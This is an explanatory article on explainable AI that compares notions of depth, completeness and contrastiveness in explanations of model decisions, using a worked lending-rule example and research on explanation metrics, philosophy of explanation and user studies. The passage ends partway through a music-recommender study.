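# Depth, comprehensiveness and contrastiveness in explanations of model decisions

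## What an explanation of a model's decision is, and how explanations differ

A machine learning model is a program that turns an input, such as the details on a loan application, into an output, such as an approval or a refusal, using numerical settings fitted to past data during training. An explanation of the model's decision is information about why or how it produced that output from that input. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) defines the term more widely, as a presentation of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior" in terms that people can understand. Reasoning here means the route from one input to one output, functioning means the model's internal workings, and behaviour means what the model does over many inputs, seen from outside. The field that studies such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

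People want explanations for different reasons. A refused applicant may want to know what to change before applying again, a regulator may want to know whether the lender's rule is lawful, and an engineer may want to find a fault. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that what counts as a good explanation depends on the goal, the recipient and the setting. An explanation can therefore do well in one respect and badly in another. Depth is how far an explanation goes beyond the single case, to general rules or to the model's inner mechanism or origin. Comprehensiveness is how much of what influenced the decision it covers. Contrastiveness is how well it explains why one outcome occurred instead of a named alternative.

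### A lending rule and the ways of explaining it

Suppose a lender scores applicants like this:

score = income in thousands + 5 × years in current job − 10 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant with an income of 30,000, two years in the job and two missed payments scores 30 + 10 − 20 = 20, so the lender refuses the loan.

Anyone who can do the arithmetic can follow this model. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such models interpretable, or glass-box, because their designers write out the decision logic explicitly and keep it small enough for a person to understand. Nauta and colleagues cite the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's caution that even a readable type of model becomes unreadable when it is too large for a person to hold in mind, as the lending rule would be with four thousand terms instead of three.

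A neural network with billions of settings can't be read this way. Researchers mostly explain such models post hoc, by applying a second procedure to the finished model. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where feasible, but note that large language models have no known interpretable form, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the network, a risk that doesn't arise with the lending rule because the rule is its own explanation.

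Explanations also differ in how many decisions they cover. A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the whole model. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) adds a middle level, the cohort explanation, which holds for a group. An example from the lending case is "for applicants with two missed payments, income plus five times years in the job must reach 60".

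Feature attribution, one of several forms of explanation that recur in the research, gives each part of the input (a feature) a number for its influence on the output. For the refused applicant, the numbers are +30 for income, +10 for years in the job and −20 for missed payments. These numbers depend on the baseline the applicant is compared with, here an imaginary applicant with zero for every feature. If the baseline is instead a typical successful applicant, who has an income of 45,000, four years in the job and no missed payments, and scores 65, the numbers become −15, −10 and −20. Income now counts against the applicant instead of in their favour, though both sets of numbers are correct. Feature attribution was the most widely used form in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 24 of whom had used it, in 16 different versions.

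A rationale is a subset of the input given as the reason for the output, without numerical scores, such as "two missed payments" for a refused loan. If the input is a text, the rationale would be a few words or a sentence. A counterfactual is a changed input and the output the model would then give, such as "with an income of 50,000, the loan would be approved". Other methods identify influential training examples, search a network's internal activity for human concepts, or produce an explanation in ordinary prose.

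### Faithful or merely plausible

Explanations in any of these forms can sound right to a reader but be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person. If the lender told the applicant that the cause was too much debt, many people would find that convincing, but the rule has no term for debt. Martens and colleagues give a similar case, in which a refusal cites "employment stability" although the model does not use it.

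The opposite failure is harder to spot. Suppose an error in the lender's records had led the model to count years in a job against applicants. A faithful explanation would then look absurd, and a reader might blame the explanation. Nauta and colleagues stress that people cannot tell by looking whether a model is flawed or the explanation of a sound model is. They cite a study by Adebayo and colleagues of heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. Some of these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple procedure that traces outlines and has no access to the model. People may see a sensible outline of an object and mistake it for evidence of how the model classified the object.

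There are better ways to test an explanation than looking at it. One is to scramble the model's settings and check that the explanation changes. If it does not, it cannot have depended on the model, though Nauta and colleagues point out that an explanation that does change may still be wrong. Another is to run the explanation method on a model whose reasoning is already known, such as the lending rule. If the method is given the same starting point and does not return something close to +30, +10 and −20, it deserves little trust on a neural network.

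Faithfulness also concerns the model rather than the world. Martens and colleagues distinguish why a system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. The lending rule explains only the denial. It can show that missed payments lowered the applicant's score, but not whether they make the applicant a bad risk.

### Three properties, one refusal

A comprehensive explanation of the refusal gives all three contributions: income added 30 points, time in the job added 10, and missed payments took away 20, leaving the total short of 40. The shorter explanation "the missed payments took away 20 points" is fully sound, meaning that each statement in it is true, but it leaves out income and time in the job.

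An explanation of a model with three features can cover all of them and still be short. Real models may use hundreds of features, which makes a comprehensive explanation long. Martens and colleagues describe a refused applicant who receives a list of the hundred most important features, when 200 dollars more in income would have been enough for approval. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) treats the trade-off between completeness and understandability as one of two basic tensions in the field.

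A contrastive explanation starts from a different question: why did the lender refuse, instead of approving? The alternative outcome, approval, is the foil. Three answers each change a single feature and bring the score to exactly 40:

- with no missed payments, 30 + 10 − 0 = 40;
- with an income of 50,000, 50 + 10 − 20 = 40;
- with six years in the job, 30 + 30 − 20 = 40.

Each of these explanations is a counterfactual with the foil as its output. They are contrastive but not comprehensive, because the applicant can't learn from them how much the other features counted. The list of contributions is comprehensive, but it is contrastive only if it is given with the threshold, since a score of 20 means little to an applicant who doesn't know that 40 was needed.

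These three are not the only possible answers. One missed payment instead of two, together with two more years in the job, also gives 40. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* points out that arbitrarily many counterfactuals are usually available and that nothing in the model marks one as better. Sokol and Flach would choose the most useful one. They prefer a counterfactual about the number of active loans to one about age, because a borrower can pay off loans. By that standard, the first answer above is the weakest, because the applicant cannot undo payments already missed. But a lender can also abuse the freedom to choose. Martens and colleagues imagine one that tells a woman to earn more, stay longer in her job and borrow less. What it tells her is true, but it withholds the fact that the model would have approved her if she had been a man.

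Two further explanations go deeper. The first gives the whole rule, including its weights and threshold, so the applicant could work out the decision for anybody. The second explains the rule itself. Suppose the lender fitted the weights to its records of past loans, and in those records one more missed payment was associated with the same increase in defaults as 10,000 less in income. That is why a missed payment has a weight of −10 when each thousand of income has a weight of 1.

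Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, use the word "depth" only for this step back into training. In their terms, an attribute explanation describes how a model used its input features, while a model explanation also covers how training data and background knowledge produced the model. Their example is a service robot that went the long way round a building and, when asked why, replies that Fred told it to go that way last week. They find that model explanations are largely missing from the research, and think they are most valuable after a failure. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge need to know which features caused the mistake and where else the system will make it.

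By that definition, the whole lending rule is not deep at all, because it applies to every applicant but contains nothing about where the weights came from. Sheh and Monteath treat how widely an explanation applies as a separate dimension, scope, which distinguishes justifying a particular decision from teaching someone how the system decides in general. The two "deeper" explanations of the refusal therefore go further on different dimensions, and a person could have either without the other.

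### The twelve properties of Nauta and colleagues

Nauta and colleagues drew twelve properties of a good explanation from the conceptual literature, all with names beginning with "Co". They also reviewed 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method, published at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. The table defines each property and applies it to the loan.

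| Property | What it concerns | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Faithfulness to the model | Missed payments really did take away 20 points |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | All three contributions appear |
| Consistency | Identical inputs should have identical explanations | A second run of the method gives the same numbers |
| Continuity | Similar inputs should have similar explanations | An applicant earning 31,000 gets nearly the same account |
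| Contrastivity | Answers to "why not?" and "what if?" | An income of 50,000 would have brought approval |
| Covariate complexity | How understandable the features are | "Missed payments", not "variable 17 squared" |
| Compactness | Size | One sentence, not a hundred |
| Composition | Format and organisation | A sentence, a table or a chart |
| Confidence | Information about certainty | A margin of error on the 20 points |
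| Context | Relevance to the user's needs | Something the applicant can act on |
| Coherence | Agreement with prior knowledge | Missed payments lower the score, as most people would expect |
| Controllability | Whether the user can influence the explanation | The applicant can ask about a different change |

A third of the 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method offered only hand-picked examples that looked reasonable, and 22 percent included a study with human subjects. Most of the papers that measured anything measured one or two of the twelve properties.

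Comprehensiveness appears in the list as completeness, which Nauta and colleagues split into two kinds. Reasoning-completeness is the extent to which an explanation describes the model's entire inner workings. Output-completeness is the extent to which it accounts for the model's output. The lending rule, printed in full, has both. A simple stand-in model trained to copy a neural network's decisions may have high output-completeness but no reasoning-completeness. If applicants from certain postcodes missed more payments, a stand-in that used postcodes instead could match the lender on every past case and still misdescribe how the lender decides.

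Output-completeness is the easier of the two to measure, but the loan example shows that an explanation can pass the checks while leaving out much of what influenced the decision. In a deletion check, the researcher removes the features that the explanation names, and the decision should change. In a preservation check, the researcher keeps only those features, and the decision should stay the same. Take the rationale "two missed payments", and let removal mean setting a feature to zero. Without the missed payments, the applicant scores 40 and gets the loan. With only the missed payments, the applicant scores −20 and is refused. The rationale passes both checks although it omits two of the three influences. Passing the preservation check is especially weak evidence here, because an applicant with every feature set to zero scores 0 and is also refused, so an empty explanation would pass too.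 The results also depend heavily on what replaces a removed feature. Nauta and colleagues report the common criticism that blanked-out inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

Contrastivity, one of the twelve properties, is defined as answering "why not?" questions, but the main tests for it check something else: whether heatmaps for two different classes differ, whether another model can recover the class from the explanation, and whether the explanation changes when the researcher retrains the model on shuffled labels. In the lending case, the attribution for "refuse" is the attribution for "approve" with every sign reversed. The two differ as much as attributions can, yet neither shows that an income of 50,000 would have been enough. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) still uses the twelve properties and treats contrastivity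 in the narrower sense, as a change in the explanation when the output changes.

None of the twelve is called depth. The review does distinguish between local and global explanations, but it uses the distinction to classify methods, not to judge quality.

### The VXAI review and the lack of an agreed list

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) is the largest catalogue of tests for explanations. It covers 362 publications that proposed new ways to score explanations without human subjects, and sorts more than 400 metrics into 41 groups. Each group serves one or more of seven aims. Parsimony (brevity) and plausibility concern the human reader, while coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency are technical. Eighteen of the groups are mainly for fidelity, and only one is mainly for efficiency.

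Dembinsky and colleagues combine completeness and correctness into one property, fidelity, because the two "cannot be meaningfully disentangled". A heatmap that marks only one of several relevant features is correct but incomplete, and one that marks all of them plus some irrelevant ones is complete but partly incorrect. They argue that both give the viewer a false picture of the model. The argument is strong for heatmaps, because viewers take an unmarked region to be one that did not matter. It is weaker for sentences. For example, "The missed payments took away 20 points" implies nothing about income, and a reader can ask about it.

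Dembinsky and colleagues classify contrastivity under plausibility, since people expect different inputs and different classes to have different explanations. That fits the tests they collected, but it fits the loan example less well, because whether an income of 50,000 would have led to approval is a fact about the model that anyone can check by running it again. Depth is again missing. The closest property they define is coverage, which is whether a method can supply some explanation for every case, not how many cases one explanation fits.

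Sokol and Flach wrote in 2020 that a consensus on the desired properties of explanations had yet to emerge. Dembinsky and colleagues compared their own list with those of earlier reviews and still found no consensus. Shorter lists continue to appear. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scores methods on faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and treats completeness as part of faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three major machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11 percent formally defined what the explanations were meant to achieve, although 56 percent claimed to test faithfulness. The language model's answers agreed with the researchers' own in 88 percent of a small sample. In the same researchers' survey of practitioners, 15 of 34 said they did not know how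 to check the quality of an explanation.

### Words with several meanings

Without an agreed list, the same word often has different meanings, and "completeness" is the worst case. Nauta and colleagues distinguish two senses. Sokol and Flach use the word in a third sense, for how well an explanation generalises beyond the case that prompted it, which is closer to depth. They suggest measuring it as the share of cases to which the explanation applies. The refused applicant's list of contributions is complete in that it includes every influence on the decision, but it is almost wholly incomplete in Sokol and Flach's sense, because +30, +10 and −20 fit only applicants with exactly the same details.

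In research on the internal parts of neural networks, "completeness" refers to an experimental test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the test as replacing every internal variable outside the explanation with a value drawn from a baseline, then checking whether the variables inside the explanation still carry enough information to produce the behaviour. This resembles the preservation check, but applies to the model's internal variables rather than its input.

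"Comprehensiveness" also has a technical sense, besides the everyday one defined above. In ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text models, it is a score for how much the model's confidence falls when someone deletes the words named in the explanation. This score may reflect more than coverage. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that widely used tests of this kind, which alter the input and observe the output, measure a mix of correctness, compactness and completeness.

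"Depth" may refer to generality, inner mechanism or training history, and some philosophers define it more strictly. A lender that promised the refused applicant a "deeper" explanation could keep the promise by providing the formula, tracing the computation inside a neural network, or disclosing its records of past loans.

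## Explanatory depth: how far an explanation generalises

In one tradition in the philosophy of science, an explanation is deeper the more "what if things had been different?" questions it lets a person answer. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) applies this idea to classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse".

The idea rests on a theory of causation that the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003. For Woodward, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. An intervention gives X a new value without affecting Y in any other way. Interventions can be hard to carry out on a patient or an economy, but they are easy to carry out on a model. An engineer can change only one field of a loan application and run the model again.

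The relevant causes are those inside the model, which may run in the opposite direction to causes in the world. In Buijsman's example, the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but not vice versa. If a program calculates the height from the shadow's length and the angle of the sun, however, the shadow's length does explain the program's output.

### Woodward's definition, applied to a model

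According to Woodward, an explanation of why Y has the value y consists of a generalisation about how Y changes with X and a statement of X's actual value. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must give y for the actual value of X, and it must give the correct value of Y for at least one intervention on X that would have changed Y.

Buijsman restates this for a model b, which gives the output b(X) for the input X. A generalisation G explains the output for the actual input X₁ if there is at least one other input X₂ such that:

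- G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε
- G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε
- b(X₁) ≠ b(X₂)

Here ε is the largest error that the person using G will accept. The lending rule takes income in thousands, adds 5 for each year in the job, subtracts 10 for each missed payment, and gives an approval if the total is 40 or more. It passes with no error. For the same applicant, it correctly gives a refusal at an income of 30,000 and an approval at 50,000.

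Much worse rules also meet the three conditions. "The lender refuses anyone who earns less than 50,000" is right about both of those inputs, but the lender would approve someone with an income of 35,000, four years in the job and no missed payments, who scores 55. Woodward's requirement of approximate truth would exclude such a rule. Buijsman intends the three conditions as a minimum and leaves differences in quality to the account of depth.

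The second input also makes the explanation contrastive, because it provides a foil, an alternative outcome to compare with the actual one. Buijsman recommends stating both contrasts. For example, an income of 30,000 rather than 50,000 explains why the lender refused rather than approved. Two widely used attribution tools, LIME and SHAP, don't let the user choose the foil. They often compare the output with the model's average output, which may not be the comparison the user wants.

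### Why a counterfactual is not enough

Suppose a baseball breaks a window. Buijsman argues that "if the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" explains this only because the listener supplies the missing generalisation, that glass breaks when something hits it fast enough. "If the Earth had been much heavier, the window would not have broken" is also true, since the ball would have dropped to the ground first, but it explains almost nothing until someone adds the physics.

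A refused borrower who is told that a higher income would have brought approval will infer a rule about income, but if the model is complex, that rule may be wrong. Sometimes there is no obvious rule to infer. One classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but gave the right label when the shovel was red or blue. This counterfactual is true and changes only the shovel's colour, but by itself it leaves the viewer puzzled.

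White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, reach the same conclusion from Woodward's theory. They imagine that a bank refuses Mr Jones a loan because he earns $32,000, and would have accepted him at $35,000. They call counterfactuals like this "at best, shallow causal explanations", because they leave out how much each cause matters, the shape of its effect and how the causes interact. This one doesn't show whether the model ignores any increase in income that falls short of $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if Mr Jones also enrolled on an MBA. They point out that physicists look for the governing equation and would not settle for a list of instances.

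The CLEAR method fits an equation to the model's behaviour around one input and compares it with counterfactuals obtained by running the model. In one example, a neural network estimated a probability of 0.26 that a person earned more than $50,000. With the person's marital status changed to "married", the network estimated 0.57 and the equation 0.61. A user can therefore see that the equation is off by 0.04 at that point.

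Understanding the model can help even an applicant who only wants a loan. White and Garcez accept that a bar chart of the main features and a few counterfactuals might be enough for a bank customer, but they also cite work by Karimi and colleagues showing that counterfactuals can fail as advice, because changing one feature may change another. Suppose the refused applicant moves to a new employer to earn the recommended 50,000. Time in the current job falls to zero, so the score is 50 + 0 − 20 = 30 and the lender refuses again, which an applicant who knew the rule could have predicted.

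### Heatmaps and extracted rules

Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, fall short of the definition for a different reason. They show which pixels matter but not how the output depends on them, and they show no alternative output. Buijsman still considers them valuable for finding faults. If the map for a tank detector highlights the sky, an engineer knows something is wrong without needing a full explanation.

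LORE, a method that extracts rules from a model's behaviour near one input, comes closer. In Buijsman's example, one rule is that the model refuses a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car. A separate counterfactual rule is that it approves if the income is above 900. Neither rule covers an income of 850, and no single rule covers both the refusal and an approval, so Buijsman concludes that LORE does not quite produce explanations.

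That verdict seems strict. Buijsman accepts other extracted rules as explanations if the set as a whole covers more than one outcome, even when each rule covers only one. A reader could also combine LORE's two rules into one generalisation that leaves out a range of incomes, and Buijsman allows that some such reconstruction may be possible. The gap matters to anyone whose income falls inside it, but it looks more like a lack of depth than a failure to explain.

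### What makes one explanation deeper than another

The measure of depth comes from a 2003 paper by Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward. They hold that a generalisation is better if it answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different, meaning it still holds under more changes to its variables and to the background conditions.

By this standard alone, a list of every possible input to a model, each with its output, would be an excellent explanation. The list would be perfectly accurate and would answer every what-if question about that model, but it would be useless to a person trying to understand the model. Buijsman objects that the list's variables are too concrete and that it covers only one model.

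The first fault is a lack of abstractness. Woodward's example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and now pecks at a scarlet object. "Because the object was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would also have pecked at other shades of red. One variable is more abstract than another if the second variable's actual value implies the first's, but not the other way round, as being scarlet implies being red. For the misread dragonfly, "these pixels are yellow" is less abstract than "the shovel is yellow", which is less abstract than "the picture is mostly yellow". The last is the best explanation if, as Buijsman thinks plausible, the classifier also labels other mostly yellow pictures as bananas.

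Even a readable kind of model can become hard to understand if its variables are too concrete. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single variable. If the true boundary between two categories is the line x = y, the tree can only approximate it in steps, with a long series of if-then rules. They consider these rules as uninformative to a person as a neural network's weights. With a more abstract variable, whether x is greater than y, the tree would need only one test.

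An explanation can also be too abstract. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall proposed the explanation that the pigeon pecked because it met "something stimulating", defined as a red object, food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to the cerebellum. This is more abstract than "red" and covers every case in which the pigeon pecks, but it is a worse explanation of why the pigeon pecked at a red object.

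Following the philosopher Thomas Blanchard, Buijsman also requires explanations to be specific. The test for specificity is to hold one variable fixed and vary the others. While the red object is present, the pigeon pecks whether or not it also gets food or a tickle, and neither changes the object's colour. The other stimuli are therefore irrelevant to this peck, and "red" is more specific than "something stimulating". The test does not favour "scarlet" over "red", because the object cannot become bordeaux while staying scarlet. Buijsman therefore prefers the more specific explanation and, where specificity is equal, the more abstract one.

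A generalisation can also be deeper because it applies to a broader range of cases, or because it is more accurate within that range. "This gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "this gene causes bungee-jumping". If only low-density cholesterol causes heart disease, "low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" is more accurate than "cholesterol causes heart disease".

Buijsman extends the idea of breadth so that an explanation can cover many models as well as many inputs. Researchers found that a classifier recognised the tench, a freshwater fish, by the fingers holding it. Anglers prize the tench, so the training photographs almost always showed one in somebody's hands. One could explain a single output by pointing to the fingers in the picture. A broader explanation is that the training data contained a strong correlation between an irrelevant feature and the correct label, and that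 using this feature was the easiest way for the model to become more accurate. The same generalisation explains why a hiring system for engineering jobs rejects women. It also suggests a remedy for the tench classifier: adding training photographs of tench with no fingers in view.

### Which models count

To measure accuracy across models, Buijsman proposes a mean squared error. G(b, X) is the output that the generalisation gives for model b and input X, and b(X) is the model's real output:

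error = sum of (G(b, X) − b(X))² over all models and inputs ÷ number of model–input pairs

Suppose G is the lending rule, and the inputs are three applicants who each have an income of 30,000 and two years in the job, with zero, one and two missed payments. The lender gives them 40, 30 and 20, as G does, so the error is 0. A second lender takes away 12 points for each missed payment and gives them 40, 28 and 16. If G has to cover both lenders, its errors for the second are 0, 2 and 4, and the mean squared error over the six pairs is 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3. A third lender ignores missed payments and gives everyone 40. Including it raises the mean squared error to 520 ÷ 9, or about 58.

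The same rule can therefore be more or less accurate, depending on which lenders count as relevant. Buijsman suggests that relevant models might be versions of the same algorithm trained on different data, or algorithms of the same type, but leaves the definition to later work. Without a definition, a person can make almost any generalisation look good or bad by choosing which models to compare.

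The formula also doesn't measure breadth, since the easiest way to reach zero error is to cover a single model. Buijsman says that a small decision tree may explain more than a larger and somewhat more accurate one, but doesn't say how much breadth or simplicity is needed to make up for a given loss of accuracy. The account can therefore rank two explanations when one is better in every respect, but often can't when each is better in some respects.

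### Whether every explanation needs a foil

Buijsman largely accepts the AI researcher Tim Miller's view that explanations are contrastive. Räz (2024) disputes this view in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. If a model is simple enough, such as a linear formula with few variables, describing the model is a full answer to the question "why this output?" The lending rule is this simple. Anyone who has it can calculate every counterfactual about an applicant, so they don't need a separate list.

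This does not seriously threaten Woodward's definition, because the full rule already covers inputs with different outputs. It does count against Buijsman's further claim that an explanation should always present a particular contrast, since for a small model the reader can choose the contrast.

Räz also warns that a foil can hide the question that matters most. Someone who asks why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it takes the lender's model for granted and focuses on what the applicant should change. They could instead ask why the lender uses this model and not another. The same applicant would have scored 40 and received the loan under a rule that didn't count missed payments.

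Nobody can take in a complete description of a large model. Räz argues that an explanation must be both factual and understandable, and that these aims conflict. A model's entire history, including its data and training, would contain everything relevant to an output, but it would overwhelm any reader. Omitting or simplifying details makes an explanation easier to understand but somewhat less accurate. Räz adds that simplicity has no agreed formal definition, so abstractness and specificity can help in choosing variables but don't determine when an explanation is simple enough.

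### Two other scales of depth

For Sheh and Monteath, depth concerns the kind of information in an explanation rather than the number of cases it covers. They separate model explanations, which go back to training, from attribute explanations, which they divide into two types. An attribute identity explanation names the features that mattered, as a saliency map does. An attribute use explanation also describes how those features mattered, which in practice means giving some information about the boundary between one decision and another.

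Besides depth and scope, explanations differ in source, meaning where their information comes from. An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision, while a post-hoc rationalisation comes from outside it, and users may be unable to tell which they have been given. Even a printout of a computer's memory at every step would count as introspective, so an introspective explanation is not necessarily useful.

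Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, build a third scale from research on animal behaviour. Its levels depend on how much of an agent's goals and expectations about others the explanation brings in. They illustrate it with a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian pushing a bicycle:

- A reactive explanation concerns the immediate input: the car's software did not recognise the person.
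- A disposition explanation adds the system's goals or beliefs: the car was keeping to the right-hand lane because its exit was near.
- A social explanation adds its model of others: the software predicted that the pedestrian would give way.
- A cultural explanation adds what others expect of it: the car had right of way, so the software predicted that the pedestrian would expect it to continue.

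A fifth type, the meta-explanation, covers how the system produced or selected the explanation itself. The table applies all three scales to the refused loan.

| Explanation of the refusal | Buijsman | Sheh and Monteath | Dazeley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions of +30, +10 and −20 | Not an explanation by itself | Attribute identity | Reactive |
| "With an income of 50,000, the loan would be approved" | Not an explanation by itself, but suggests one | Attribute use, for one point on the boundary | Reactive |
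| "With two missed payments, income plus five times years in the job must reach 60" | An explanation, but a narrow one | Attribute use | Reactive |
| The whole rule, with its threshold | Deeper, but limited to one lender | Attribute use | Reactive |
| How past loans produced the weights | Broad, if the account also fits other lenders | Model | No clear place |

The scales differ most on the whole rule, which is much deeper than the counterfactual by Buijsman's standard but at the same level as it on the other two scales. Dazeley and colleagues say that systems built only to predict, such as decision trees and image classifiers, have no inherent motivations, so it makes little sense to ask about their goals. On that view, nothing the lender adds about the rule can raise the explanation above the reactive level. A meta-explanation would still be useful, because the applicant could learn from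 it why the lender chose the counterfactual about income over all the others.

Only the explanation of the weights reaches Sheh and Monteath's deepest level. Like the broad explanation of the tench classifier, it traces a model's behaviour to patterns in its training data. But it cannot replace the rule, because the applicant would still need the weights and threshold to work out the decision.

### What people learn from narrow explanations

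If depth matters, people should understand a model better from a generalisation than from separate cases. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested something close to this with a fictitious system that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. The first experiment had 45 participants without diabetes, who imagined having it. One group saw rules, such as the temperature above which the advice would have been different. Another saw two past situations, one where the system had correctly given the same advice and one where the alternative had been correct. A third group saw no explanation. After 18 practice cases, everyone predicted the system's advice in 30 new cases and named the factor that decided each.

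The rules had a small positive effect on understanding. According to Buijsman's summary, people who saw rules were better at naming the decisive factor but no better at predicting the advice, while those who saw examples did no better than the control group on either task. Buijsman takes this as support for generalisations over lone counterfactuals. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the rules may not have helped prediction because each was too narrow, applying to only one decision. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because no group received a broad rule. The groups were also small, averaging 15 people.

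In a second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues had another 45 people choose the dose themselves, after practice in which the system's advice was wrong a third of the time. Both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than giving no explanation.

Narrow explanations may also give people too much confidence. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices and natural phenomena after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimate their knowledge of how things work more than their knowledge of facts, such as the names of capital cities, or procedures, such as baking.

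In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people learning about a loan model. The model combined 100 decision trees to predict the risk that a borrower would miss a payment. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a table, with colours showing each feature's Shapley value, which is the feature's share of the difference between that prediction and the average one. They could load more requests or invent their own. They then wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and saw their results. Forty people did this under supervision and 107 did it online. Both groups rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage.

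| Average self-rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | Not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's confidence, but the test results then lowered it to below its starting level. The supervised group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly on average, and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. People had therefore learned something about the model, though much less than they believed. The study can't show how much they learned from the Shapley values, because every group saw them before taking the test.

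Six supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest where participants' understanding went wrong. All six noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that gender also mattered. Each Shapley value was specific to one borrower, and participants had trouble telling which patterns would hold for the next borrower.

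Writing an explanation exposed some of these gaps, but only in the supervised group, whose average rating fell by 0.65 points. The online group's rating barely changed at that stage. Its members had spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 9.8 minutes in the supervised group. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining a model to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people willing to make the effort.

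## A music recommender study of accurate and complete explanations

Fuller explanations take more effort to read, and designers often assume users won't make that effort. The music service Pandora, for example, used to explain each recommended song in a single sentence. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues asked whether such short explanations keep people from understanding a recommender well enough to correct its mistakes.

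The study distinguished soundness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"), which a designer can vary independently. Completeness is comprehensiveness applied to a whole system rather than to one decision. Telling the refused applicant only about the missed payments is sound but incomplete. Adding that the lender's rule tests for nothing else would make the explanation unsound.

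### The recommender and the four treatments

Each participant named five artists for an imagined playlist. The recommender searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm and found the 15 whose listening best matched those artists. It then took the 25 most popular songs by each of the 20 other artists these listeners played most, which gave 500 candidate songs.

The recommender chose among the candidates using 100 decision trees, which tested features such as a song's tempo, loudness and danceability. Each tree learned from a different random sample of songs, a technique called bagging. Some of the songs were played by the 15 similar listeners and some by people with very different tastes. The trees voted on every candidate, and the eight songs with the most certain positive results became the playlist.

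Kulesza and colleagues lowered soundness by explaining a simpler model instead of the real trees. The medium-soundness version explained a single tree trained to copy the votes of the hundred real ones, and the lowest-soundness version explained a tree that tested only one feature. They lowered completeness by removing kinds of information and showing fewer of the 15 similar listeners.

| Treatment | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Certainty of the prediction | Flowchart of the whole process |
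|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium on both | One stand-in tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| Sound but incomplete | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but unsound | Stand-in tree with one feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Everyone also received a list of all the song features the recommender could use. "Complete" is relative here, since even the fullest explanation of a song by Nirvana showed only four of the hundred trees.

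Seventeen people aged 19 to 34 took part, none with a background in computer science. Kulesza and colleagues randomly assigned five to the medium treatment and four to each of the others. The participants listened to their playlists with the explanations on paper in front of them, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it. They answered a questionnaire at the end. Each participant's score for understanding was the number of correct statements they made about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

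### Understanding

The sound and complete group took three of the top four scores, none of them above 8.4, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The complete but unsound group had the second-highest average, while the sound but incomplete group's scores were among the worst. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the sound and complete explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to strike the best balance.

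People in the two high-completeness groups named an average of 5.5 features that the recommender used and 4.6 that it did not, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for the other participants. Understanding of how the system chose artists also rose with completeness, but it fell as soundness rose, probably because people who saw the real trees pored over them and looked at the flowchart less often (0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 in the unsound group). They also expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the other participants.

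Few participants used the flowchart, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Only two people mentioned the certainty figure. Every participant at some point thought the recommender had information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though the list of features in front of them was complete. One reread the list several times and still asked whether the system considered lyrics.

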